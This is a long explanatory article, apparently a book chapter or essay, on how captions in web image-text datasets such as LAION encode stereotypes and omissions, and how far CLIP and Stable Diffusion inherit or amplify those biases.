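Men rose by 57%. People labelled Middle Eastern rose by 206% and people labelled Black by 51%, with smaller rises for Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people. White and East Asian people each fell by 22%.

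If Middle Eastern people made up 5% of all labelled images, a 206% rise would take their share to 15.3% among images with crime words. The rise means that an image of a Middle Eastern person is 3.06 times as likely as the average labelled image to have a crime word beside it. Such images can still be rare. If one image in 500 has a crime word overall, about three in 500 do for this group. If White people made up 60% of all labelled images, a 22% fall would take their share to about 47% among images with crime words, so in this example there would still be about three White people beside crime words for every Middle Eastern person.

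The list of crime words includes "thug" and "terrorist", but also ordinary court-reporting terms like "arrest", "warrant", "prosecution" and "acquittal". It also includes "battery", which on the web refers more often to phone batteries than to assaults. A crime word in the alt text shows at most that the page had something to do with crime. The person in the picture could be a suspect, a victim, a police officer, a lawyer or a minister who has promised to fight corruption.

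One check by Girrbach and colleagues helps separate the effect of the pictures from that of the captions. They told a chat model to describe each boxed person objectively and without emotional language. Crime words appeared in only 0.1% to 0.3% of these descriptions, but they were about twice as common for Middle Eastern people as for White people, and nearly three times as common for men as for women. In the original alt text, the gap between Middle Eastern and White people is about fourfold (3.06 divided by 0.78). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts people and the other images, and the chat model has its own biases. But they suggest that a good part of the association comes from which photographs people publish, such as pictures of armed conflict, and would remain if somebody rewrote every caption in neutral language.

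The labelling may also add to the effect. The race classifier learned its Middle Eastern category from pictures captioned with names such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen, many of which presumably come from war reporting. If it learned to use uniforms or rubble as clues, it would label more people as Middle Eastern in war photographs, which are the most likely to have a crime word in their captions. Random errors would instead reduce the differences between groups. The human check covered only 648 images and did not examine news photographs separately, so it can't show which kind of error is larger.

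The researchers measured sentiment with VADER, a rule-based tool that adds up positive and negative words. It rates "Our friendly team" as positive because of the word "friendly". Excluding neutral texts, 33% of the texts beside images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The figure for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any racial group. The researchers found the same difference between men and women with a trained sentiment classifier. Like the crime words, these scores depend on the subject of the page, so a text about mourners after a bombing is rated negative even if its writer is sympathetic.

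The last of these analyses looked for topics that are unusually common for each combination of gender and race. It used the descriptions written by the chat model and not the alt text, so it is about what the pictures show. The researchers sorted the descriptions with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an embedding down into recurring features, and matched each feature to the nearest of 2,392 topic names. They then scored each pairing of group *i* and topic *t* by its pointwise mutual information:

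$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t)=\log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

The score is zero when the topic is no more common in the group than elsewhere. The leading topics for Middle Eastern men included Islam, firearms and the military. Those for Black men included basketball, American football and assault, while those for Southeast Asian women included fruit, vegetables and markets. The leading topics for White women included beauty pageants, flowers and pregnancy, and those for White men included ice hockey, ageing and men's health.

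Girrbach and colleagues interpret the blandness of the White lists as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset. Group size may explain some of the blandness, because larger groups tend to have less distinctive lists. If White men are 30% of the labelled people, their share of any topic can be at most about 3.3 times their overall share, whereas a group at 2% could reach 50 times. The matching is also imprecise in places. The original lists link Black women to curling and volcanic eruptions, and Southeast Asians to the programming language Java, evidently because of the island.

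### Faces and expressions

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse through the links in LAION-5B. LAION then took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023 (LAION, 2023) and re-released LAION-5B as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers, along with millions of other image-text pairs that its filters flagged as suspicious.

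Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) audited this cleaned version in *Unmasking LAION-5B*. Cleaning had removed only about 1% of its pairs, too few to change the overall mix of people much. They drew just over a million links, half from the English part and half from the multilingual part, and could download 464,161 of the images. After they discarded faces smaller than 48 pixels, 79,902 faces remained. The classifiers FairFace and DeepFace estimated age, gender and race, and Emo-AffectNet labelled the expression.

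More than half of the links failed, whereas Girrbach and colleagues recovered about nine-tenths of LAION-400M in 2022. The failures are unlikely to be random, because online shops remove old products and small sites disappear, while encyclopedias and government departments tend to keep their pages. The sample therefore covers only the pictures still online, and a model trained in 2022 learned from a different mix.

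Dominguez-Catena and colleagues give a margin of error of about half a percentage point for the proportions they report, but this covers only sampling error. FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, depending on the language of the dataset, while DeepFace classified more than 70% of the same faces as male, though both tools are over 90% accurate on standard benchmarks. That gap of ten points or more matters far more than the sampling error. Among the people to whom Girrbach and colleagues could assign a single gender, 55% were men. All three figures show a male majority, but none is a precise measurement.

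Both tools also classify 50% to 60% of the faces as White and most as belonging to people between 20 and 39, and in both sets of results the women are younger than the men. Women are over-represented up to the age of 30 according to FairFace, or 40 according to DeepFace, and men are over-represented after that. FairFace finds slightly more Black women than expected, while DeepFace finds fewer than expected. The multilingual part is only a little more racially diverse than the English part and has a larger majority of men.

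To measure the link between gender and expression, the researchers used Ducher's Z. Let $p_g$ be the share of faces in a group, $p_y$ the share with an expression, and $p_{gy}$ the share with both. When the two occur together more often than chance would predict,

$$Z=\frac{p_{gy}-p_g\,p_y}{\min(p_g,p_y)-p_g\,p_y}$$

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the largest excess that the two shares allow. A Z of 0 means no association, and 1 means the strongest possible one. A corresponding formula for negative associations gives values down to -1. Z was 0.42 for men and anger (confidence interval 0.40 to 0.43) and 0.19 for women and happiness.

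Suppose 60% of the faces are male and 2% are angry. If gender and anger were unrelated, 1.2% of all faces would be both male and angry, and at most 2% could be. A Z of 0.42 means the actual figure is 42% of the way from 1.2% to 2%, or 1.536%. About 77% of the angry faces (1.536 / 2) would then be male, compared with 60% of all faces.

The two measures can rank associations in opposite orders, as the illustrative figures used above show:

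| Example | Share of all | Share of the subset | Relative change | Ducher's Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, crime-word images | 5% | 15.3% | +206% | 0.11 |
| Men, angry faces | 60% | 76.8% | +28% | 0.42 |

The first Z assumes that crime words are rarer than the group. Relative change is large when a group's share rises a lot compared with its starting share, which happens more easily when the group is small. Z is large when the share rises by much of the amount it could have risen. A reader who sees only "+206%" or only "0.42" can't tell which association is stronger, and there may be no single answer. The shares themselves are more informative than either measure.

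Anger is also difficult to recognise. Emo-AffectNet correctly labels 66.4% of the faces in its own benchmark, which also consists of pictures from the internet. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues mention a stereotype of angry men and happy women that psychologists have studied. If the people who labelled the benchmark shared it, the classifier could have learned to label men's neutral faces as slightly angry, and it would overcount angry men in any dataset. The narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because the same classifier labelled every face. The researchers call for a check against human labels, which would require labellers who are less prone to the stereotype than the classifier.

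### Does an association amount to a value?

None of these audits measured people's values directly. The association between Middle Eastern people and crime words could come from how much English-language newspapers cover war and terrorism, from writers who choose harsher words for some people than for others, or from openly hostile pages. The first reflects a norm about which events deserve a photograph, and only the other two contain a judgement about the people shown. Results based on the 63 words combine all three.

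Splitting the list by word would help show whether news coverage explains the result. If the Middle Eastern share rose as much for "thug" as for "prosecution", news coverage would be a poor explanation, because newspapers rarely use "thug" in a caption. A better test would compare the words that writers chose for different people in photographs of similar scenes, such as arrests. The labels that Girrbach and colleagues made would allow this, but so far the researchers have used them to predict the gender bias of trained models instead.

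Sentiment is an even less direct guide to values. The text beside images of women is more positive than the text beside images of men, but the hate detector also flags it more often. Both can be true because a pornographic caption may be full of admiring adjectives and still treat the woman with contempt. A negative caption about a murder, on the other hand, expresses the view, shared by nearly everyone, that murder is bad.

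Some alt text states a value outright, such as a slur or praise for somebody's looks. A slur expresses the contempt of whoever wrote it, but how often slurs appear in a dataset depends on how often their writers published, which may have little to do with how many people agree. One agency photograph in 500 newspapers can produce 500 image-text pairs, and a pornographic site that generates its pages automatically can produce many thousands. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier work that found that nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates.

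## What do caption writers leave unsaid?

The audits counted words that people had written, but caption writers leave out almost everything that is true of a picture, especially what readers would assume anyway. Nobody would caption the clinic's photograph "a nurse who is awake". If the alt text were "nurse without a mask", a reader would infer that somebody expected her to wear one.

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things are true and how often people say them. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that, in written text, "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention. A model that treated word frequencies as real-world frequencies would rate murder as more common than breathing.

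Caption writers are especially likely to leave norms unsaid, because people take them for granted. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examines a collection of over 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by paid annotators. One annotator wrote that a little boy was eating pie "without utensils". The phrase shows that the annotator thinks people should eat pie with a fork, but someone describing a boy with a fork would probably just write "a boy eating pie". To learn the norm from captions like these, a model would have to infer why the annotator mentioned the missing utensils.

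### One picture, several true captions

Kamath and colleagues use the example of a picture of a cat and a dog. Most people would caption it "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" may be equally true, and "there are no parrots" is true too, but both sound odd as captions. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this oddness with four maxims that speakers follow and expect others to follow. Speakers try to say as much as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), to say only what they have grounds to believe (Quality), to keep to the point (Relevance), and to be clear and brief (Manner).

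Caption writers tend not to say that a cat is "left of" a dog, because this is more detail than most readers need and it is unclear whether it means the viewer's left or the dog's. They don't mention that a photograph contains no parrots, because that is irrelevant. They also leave out claims like "the dog is about to chase the cat", which would be a guess about something a photograph can't show. Counting takes effort and the exact number seldom helps, so people write "a group of cats" when they could have counted six.

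What a listener needs to be told depends on the question a remark answers, which is usually unspoken. Linguists call this the question under discussion. If the owner has just adopted one of the two animals and a friend asks which, "the one on the left" is the natural reply. If a landlord has banned birds, even "there are no parrots" is useful. On a web page, the headline and surrounding text help establish the question, but LAION's image-text pairs include only the image and its caption, without that context.

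### Counting what is missing

Kamath and colleagues predicted from these maxims that captions would seldom mention where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happens before or after. They searched several datasets, including LAION-2B-en, for a few keywords of each kind. They then read 100 examples of each kind from each dataset to estimate how often the word was used in the intended sense, about something visible. "Jeans under $25", for example, doesn't put the jeans under anything. These are the results for LAION-2B-en:

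| Subject | Keywords | Captions with a keyword | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | "on top of", "under", "left of", "right of" | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Number | "two" to "ten", "2" to "10" | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Negation | "not", "n't" | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Time | "before", "after" | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions.

The keyword lists are very narrow. They omit "behind", "no" and "without", so the caption about the pie wouldn't have counted as a negation. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) reports a broader search, which found negations in 27 of 5,070 English descriptions from Flickr30K, or 0.5%. Kamath and colleagues estimate 0.1% for COCO, another set of descriptions by paid annotators. The pictures differ, but the comparison suggests the true rate of negation could be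 several times their estimate and still be well below 1%.

The four expressions of position may be hard to learn for reasons other than rarity, since even 0.1% of 2.32 billion captions is more than two million. Kamath and colleagues argue that such words are harder to learn than colours. Black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" have little visual content in common. The contrastive loss also does little to make CLIP learn them. The words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough to match "a cat left of a dog" to its picture among thousands of others. "Left of" would help only if the batch also contained a similar picture with the animals the other way round.

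### What the models could and couldn't do

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing tests to find out whether models had learned these skills anyway. The position test has 412 images of two household objects, with captions that differ only in "on", "under", "left of" or "right of". The counting test has 507 images with two to ten objects of one kind. In the time test, the model chooses between "before" and "after" captions for 200 images. For the negation test, the researchers cropped 800 objects from photographs and wrote four captions for each in the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]". Only one of the four captions is true.

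The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are open chat models, and the last three are commercial ones.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, five sizes | 26.0–30.6 | 43.4–64.1 | 11.5–13.2 | 52.0–59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
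| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |

Pairs of expert annotators scored 100% on all four tests.

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". If a banana is yellow, curved and ripe, and the true caption says it is not blue, a model that skips "not" will prefer a caption that mentions "yellow", "curved" or "ripe" and reject the correct one. Such a model fails more often the better it recognises attributes, which is the pattern Kamath and colleagues found. GPT-4o also scored below chance, although its language model must have encountered "not" very often in ordinary text.

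The paper's title is a claim about scale, and the main evidence for it comes from 32 OpenCLIP models. They differ in network size, in the amount of LAION data (80 million, 400 million or two billion pairs) and in how many pairs they processed during training, counting repeats (3, 13 or 34 billion). As computing power increased, the error rate fell steeply on ImageNet, but it didn't fall on position and time, and on negation it fell very slightly and stayed at about 87%. Counting improved with scale, but by the paper's extrapolation it would take several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people. The counting images came from LAION, though with simplified captions, so the models may have seen them in training.

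Kamath and colleagues also tested whether captions from other languages would supply what English captions omit. They compared a small OpenCLIP model whose training data included foreign alt text translated into English with a model of the same size trained on LAION's English captions. The model with translated captions did no better on position (27.4% against 30.6%) or time (51.5% against 58.5%), and much worse on counting (23.3% against 43.4%). It scored slightly higher on negation (15.5% against 11.5%), but still far below chance. The researchers conclude that speakers of all languages omit these things, but a single model can't establish that. If foreign writers left out numbers just as often as English ones, the translated captions should have made little difference to counting, so the 20-point drop suggests that the two models also differed in some other way.

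### Has scale overcome the problem since?

The commercial models in that comparison date from 2024, and several already scored above 90% on position, counting or time. Tests from late 2026 show that counting is now reliable for small groups but not for crowded scenes. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and found all nine close to perfect on up to four dots. The largest number of dots a model could count with 80% accuracy ranged from 3 to about 150 across the models. On photographs of two to ten objects, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 92.2% of the time, but on photographs of 8 to 80 objects the best score was 52%.

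Mixed scenes are also hard. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a specialised perception model that counts correctly in about 90% of ordinary photographs, but in only about 40% of scenes where it has to pick out one kind of object among several. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, answered 65.6% of them correctly at least once in three tries, and no model got above 27.5% on counting. The researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so these scores measure performance on the remaining hard cases and are weak evidence about everyday use.

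Progress on negation is less clear. In September 2026, Jiang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* that current models still struggled to describe what was missing from a scene. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test in which negation hurt smaller models more than larger ones, so larger chat models do seem to handle it better. Models also struggle with what a picture only implies. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition. It attributed 41% of them to inferences about what the image doesn't show, such as past events or people's motives, and 53% to perception.

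The claim in the title therefore holds for CLIP-type models trained on more of the same captions, with counting as a partial exception. It would be wrong if it meant that large multimodal models can't learn these skills. But the chat models had more than scale to help them. The makers of the commercial models don't disclose enough to show what made the difference, but Molmo's developers told their annotators to mention counts and positions. This fits the researchers' more practical conclusion that developers should collect the missing information on purpose.

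It is also unclear how much of the counting problem comes from captions. *CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes the problem to image-text pairs, which give models almost no training signal about number. Jia and colleagues cite work that found a model's visual features contained the right count, but the model misread it when producing its answer. If that is the main fault, better captions would help only to the extent that they improve this last step.

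### Asking people to say it

Annotators can easily supply what they normally leave out. Kamath and colleagues asked online workers to caption 100 photographs from COCO under four sets of instructions, three from existing datasets and a fourth that the researchers wrote to ask for all four kinds of information. Captions had to be at least eight words long. The table shows how many captions out of 100 contained each kind.

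| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Written for the experiment | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, workers were told to give counts and positions, so they mentioned those more often, but they still said almost nothing about time. COCO's low figure for time is partly due to its rules, which forbid describing what might have happened in the past or future. When workers had to write at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, they mentioned position and number about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation or a reference to time.

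This is good evidence that people leave these things out by choice, since people described them in the same photographs when asked. As a rough test of whether models can learn from such requested text, Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting. They took the counting examples from an existing set of questions, as a substitute for captions written to their instructions. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary training data, a difference of about 19 images out of 507.

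Negation poses a further difficulty, because a worker who has to mention something absent can always find something. Jiang and colleagues point out that noting an absent basketball is usually correct but trivial. An absence matters only in relation to a goal, and the researchers chose safety. One of their captions describes a man using an unguarded angle grinder without a face shield or a nearby fire extinguisher. Each missing item corresponds to a workshop safety rule, so the caption comes close to stating norms that "man using an angle grinder" would leave out. To produce the captions, the researchers had GPT-4o list what was missing from each picture, used multimodal models to turn the lists into captions, and checked the results by hand.

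### Who gets an adjective?

People treat each other's characteristics in the same way. Linguists call a category "marked" when speakers add something to the plain word to name it, as in "lioness", and "unmarked" when the plain word is enough, as "lion" is for males. Van Miltenburg looked for this pattern in the Flickr30K descriptions of babies. Of the 697 pictures described with the word "baby", 504 showed white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 Black babies. A search for phrases such as "Asian baby" found that annotators had mentioned ethnicity for five of the white babies (1%), three of the Asian babies (5%) and four of the Black babies (11%). They sometimes labelled the mother instead of an Asian baby.

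These numbers are small, and the search would have missed less predictable wording, but they still show how selective mention distorts the data. White babies made up 83% of the three groups but only five of the twelve babies whose ethnicity anyone mentioned. A model that relied on the labels alone would greatly underestimate how many of the babies were white, and it could learn from many examples that "baby" with no ethnicity given means a white baby.

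Van Miltenburg and colleagues later compared English, German and Dutch descriptions of 1,014 Flickr30K pictures, with five descriptions per picture in each language. German and Dutch annotators called people white only to contrast them with someone else in the same picture. English annotators did the same, with only five exceptions. The researchers don't take such labels as proof of prejudice. Some of the people were wearing traditional dress, such as kilts, which is meant to signal group membership. Annotators who have to describe a dull picture may also mention any detail they notice.

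CLIP has a similar default. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested it on 86,744 face photographs from the FairFace dataset, in which online workers had labelled each person's apparent race, gender and age. CLIP compared each photograph with "a photo of a person" and with seven texts that named a race or ethnicity. "A photo of a person" scored highest for 47.9% of the White people, under 17% of the Middle Eastern people and about 5% or less of each of the other five groups. When the alternatives named a gender instead, it scored highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. When they named an age range, it scored highest for 57.9% of people in their thirties but only 6.7% of people over 70.

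A later check, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), compared the plain text only with the label for the person's own group. On three sets of faces, CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a white person" for White people 51%, 54% and 33% of the time. In two of the sets, the figure was much lower for the other groups. Chance would be 50%, so for White people CLIP seems to score each text higher roughly equally often, while for other people it shows a clear tendency to score the text that names their race higher.

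Selective captions could produce this result. If writers put "Asian woman" under some pictures and just "woman" under pictures of White women, the contrastive loss would tie "Asian" to Asian women's faces and leave "woman" closer to White women's faces. But a dataset with a large majority of White faces might have the same effect even if writers never mentioned race, because "person" would mostly accompany White people. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the two causes for CLIP itself without the training pairs. The ambiguity of "white" is a less likely explanation, since "black" is also a common colour word.

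The default shows up in other tests too. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (2022), Wolfe and Caliskan tested CLIP and two other models that combine language and images. They found that the models associated words for a collective in-group more strongly with White people than with Asian, Black or Latino people. Image generators make the default visible, because a picture of "a person" has to show someone in particular. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites earlier research in which Stable Diffusion's pictures for that prompt most resembled light-skinned Western men.

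Removing all mention of race from captions wouldn't necessarily be fairer. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, blind and low-vision people want race mentioned in certain contexts. A blind reader who hears only "a woman" can't check the picture and may have to assume a default race.

### What changes from one language to another

Which group goes unmarked depends on what is ordinary where the caption writer lives. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recount that English-speaking annotators called a woman in one photograph "Asian", while Chinese annotators called her "middle-aged". In another project, Japanese workers described so many of COCO's mostly Western pictures as "foreign" or "overseas" that the organisers changed the instructions to stop them.

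Familiarity also affects how specific people's descriptions are. Three Dutch annotators recognised that a photograph of a man beside a pond was taken in Paris, and one correctly named the Tuileries garden. The American and German annotators mostly wrote about his sweatshirt, the chair and the fountain.

Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) measured such differences on a larger scale in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*. They used about 3,600 pictures from around the world with captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. GPT-4 translated the captions into English, and software then extracted the objects, attributes and relations they mentioned. The researchers compared sets of three captions in one language with sets of three in different languages, so that ordinary variation between captions would affect both.

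The mixed-language caption sets contained 46.0% more objects on average (4.35 against 2.98), 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes. Captions in any two languages shared 63.1% of the objects they mentioned but only 39.5% of the relations. Many of the objects missing from the English captions were in the background. Translation errors probably explain little of this, since native speakers judged that 98% of the important visual information had survived translation.

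Models pick up these habits. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a captioning model, each on captions from one language translated into English, and each copy did best on test captions from its own language. Translating English captions for use in other languages therefore has a drawback, because the translations keep English speakers' choices about what to mention. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) reports improvements for German and Japanese from rewriting the captions' content as well as translating it. The differences between languages are also a reason not to filter datasets down to English.

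The habit of not mentioning what is absent seems more widely shared. In the same 5,070 descriptions per language, van Miltenburg and colleagues counted 11 negations in Dutch, 20 in German and 27 in English. Annotators in all three languages used a negation for only one picture, of a man with two prosthetic legs, whom they described as having no legs. But Dutch, German and English are closely related, and the annotators came from countries with much in common, so their agreement is weak evidence about what people leave out in Japanese or Hausa.

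## How much of a dataset's stereotyping passes into models?

Outsiders can check the associations of models trained on LAION's public data against the training captions, but they can't do this for CLIP because OpenAI's captions are private. For a LAION-trained model, researchers can count how often a word accompanies pictures of women or men in the training pairs, then measure how strongly the model connects the word with each.

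Suppose a quarter of the training pictures with "mechanic" in their captions show women. An image generator that shows women for a quarter of its mechanics has inherited the imbalance, and one that shows women for only a tenth has amplified it. Balancing the captions ought to fix inheritance, but amplification would need some further explanation. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, largely because people word captions and prompts differently.

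### Association tests

The usual tool for CLIP-type models is an association test, a relative of the psychological tests that time how quickly people pair words. In the version that Girrbach and colleagues used, *c* is the embedding of a word, *F* is a set of pictures of women and *M* is a set of pictures of men:

$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_F-\bar s_M}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar s_F$ and $\bar s_M$ are the word's average cosine similarities with the pictures in *F* and in *M*, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its similarities with the pictures in both groups. A positive score means the word is closer to the pictures of women. Suppose "nurse" has similarities of 0.26 and 0.22 with two pictures of women, and 0.23 and 0.19 with two pictures of men. The averages are 0.24 and 0.21, which differ by 0.03. The standard deviation of all four numbers is 0.025, so the score is 0.03 / 0.025, or 1.2. If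 the groups are the same size, the score can't go above 2 or below -2.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes words comparable, but it removes the size of the gap from the score. If the four similarities were 0.226, 0.222, 0.223 and 0.219, the score would still be 1.2. A search for "nurse" would still rank the four pictures in the same order, but a gap of 0.003 would seldom affect the model's choice between "nurse" and "doctor" for a single picture.

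*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) applied a more general version of the test to 131 CLIP-type models. This version compares two groups on two opposite attributes, for example flowers and insects on pleasantness and unpleasantness. For each flower or insect, it subtracts the average similarity to unpleasant things from the average similarity to pleasant things. It then calculates the score from these differences in the same way as before.

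### Comparing the captions with the model

Girrbach and colleagues compared data and models one social category at a time, such as "sailor", "client" or "homeowner". Most of the categories came from a list of 3,488 that earlier researchers had used to study image search. The rest came from a list of 405 terms in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which had already examined occupations in LAION-400M to try to explain OpenCLIP's biases. The team dropped words that were missing from WordNet, a lexical database, or that appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M. This left 2,261 categories from the first list and 356 from the second.

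To measure dataset bias, they found every alt text that contained the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and computed the share with women. To measure model bias in CLIP, they ran the association test. They then drew the best straight line through the points and calculated how well it fitted:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (b_c-\hat b_c)^2}{\sum_c (b_c-\bar b)^2}$$

$b_c$ is the model's bias for category *c*, $\hat b_c$ is the value the line predicts for it, and $\bar b$ is the average over all categories. An $R^2$ of 1 means every point lies on the line, and 0 means the line predicts no better than the average.

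For a small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ was 0.57 on computer-generated faces, 0.64 on a separate set of images of people, and 0.71 on pictures from LAION-400M itself. The last figure is the least independent because the model was trained on the same collection. Girrbach and colleagues found similar results across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for the shorter list, probably because it has many adjectives that often describe things other than people.

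They also tested two early versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 and 1.4, with prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They generated 742,000 images, 100 per category from each version, and kept only those with one person whose gender a chat model could label. The share of women in LAION-400M's captions predicted the share in the generated images with an $R^2$ of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Both versions had trained on subsets of LAION-5B instead, so the fit might have been better with captions from their actual training data.

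### What "60–70% predicted" means

The paper sums up these results by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias. That could easily be misread as saying that 60–70% of the dataset's bias passes into the model. In fact $R^2$ measures how well the data predict which categories lean further towards women or men than others, and it doesn't measure how far they lean. These three invented generators would all have an $R^2$ of 1:

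| Women in the training pictures | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 30% |

Generator A reproduces the data's gender imbalance exactly. Generator B exaggerates it, whether the data skews towards men or women, and Generator C shows mostly men for everything. A high $R^2$ is therefore possible in all three cases.

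In the plots, Stable Diffusion appears to behave somewhat like both B and C. Girrbach and colleagues describe an S-shaped relationship that pushes categories towards all-male or all-female output, and for many categories with mostly women in the data, the model still generated mostly men. In CLIP, categories with roughly equal numbers of women and men tended to lean male. Curved lines fitted only slightly better than straight ones, raising $R^2$ by 0.01 to 0.03.

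A CLIP model trained from scratch must get its associations from its training pairs, but the fit doesn't show whether they come from the captions that the researchers counted. A model could link "midwife" to women because women appear beside that word, or because "midwife" appears beside "pregnancy" and "pregnancy" appears beside women. Deleting every picture of a female midwife would remove only the first route. Words that are female or male by definition, such as "bride", would also improve the fit without being stereotypes. To find out what direct co-occurrence contributes, researchers would have to change it and retrain the model.

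Some of the unexplained 30–40% must be noise rather than amplification. A word needed only 100 appearances to qualify, and if 25 of those images showed only women or only men, the measured share of women would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. Indirect associations, labelling errors and quirks of training presumably account for some of the rest.

The numbers were also too small for the researchers to reach a conclusion about race. If a group makes up 2% of the people in the data, those 25 pictures would include an average of 0.5 people from it. Common words would give better estimates, but most words co-occurred too rarely with people who weren't White for a reliable one. The researchers propose controlled experiments on rebalanced data, which no one has run yet. So far, the strong link between Middle Eastern people and crime words in LAION-400M has been measured only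 in the data, not in the models.

Girrbach and colleagues tested 59 crime words, and all except "felony" leaned male in both the captions and the CLIP model. The words that leaned furthest in the captions were only slightly more likely to lean furthest in the model. This is weaker evidence against the model learning the stereotype from the captions than it seems, because when nearly all the words lean the same way, there is little variation left to predict.

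### How captions can make a model look worse than its data

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured amplification directly. They chose 62 occupations and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images for each one with each of four prompts, such as "A portrait photo of a mechanic". For comparison they sampled 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned it. CLIP labelled perceived gender in both sets. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

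$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

If women make up 25% of the training data and 10% of the output, the gap from an even split grows from 25 points to 40, an increase of 15 points. For version 1.4, the average increase over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like substantial amplification.

But none of the prompts indicated gender, whereas 59.5% of the captions did. That rate also varied with the gender of the person pictured. Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women included a gender word or other explicit sign of gender, compared with 30% of those for men. This is the same habit of mentioning gender when it is unexpected for the job that leads people to write "male nurse" for a man but just "nurse" for a woman.

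Suppose a dataset has 100 training pictures of mechanics, 25 of women and 75 of men. Removing the pictures whose captions state a gender leaves about 8 women and 52 men, so women make up only 13% of the pictures captioned with plain "mechanic". A generator that shows 13% women for the prompt "a mechanic" would match that share, but would appear to amplify bias by 12 percentage points when compared with all 100 pictures.

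Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that resembled the prompts more closely:

| Training captions used in the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt that don't state a gender | 4.35 |
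| Any caption, reused word for word as the prompt | 0.68 |

The last row makes the model look better than it should, because it includes captions that stated a gender. The generated person matched the stated gender 98% of the time, which left little room for stereotyping. Reusing only the captions that stated no gender as prompts gave 2.05 points. The fourth row is a fairer estimate for ordinary use, though it ranges from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The wording can even change which gender appears more often, as "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

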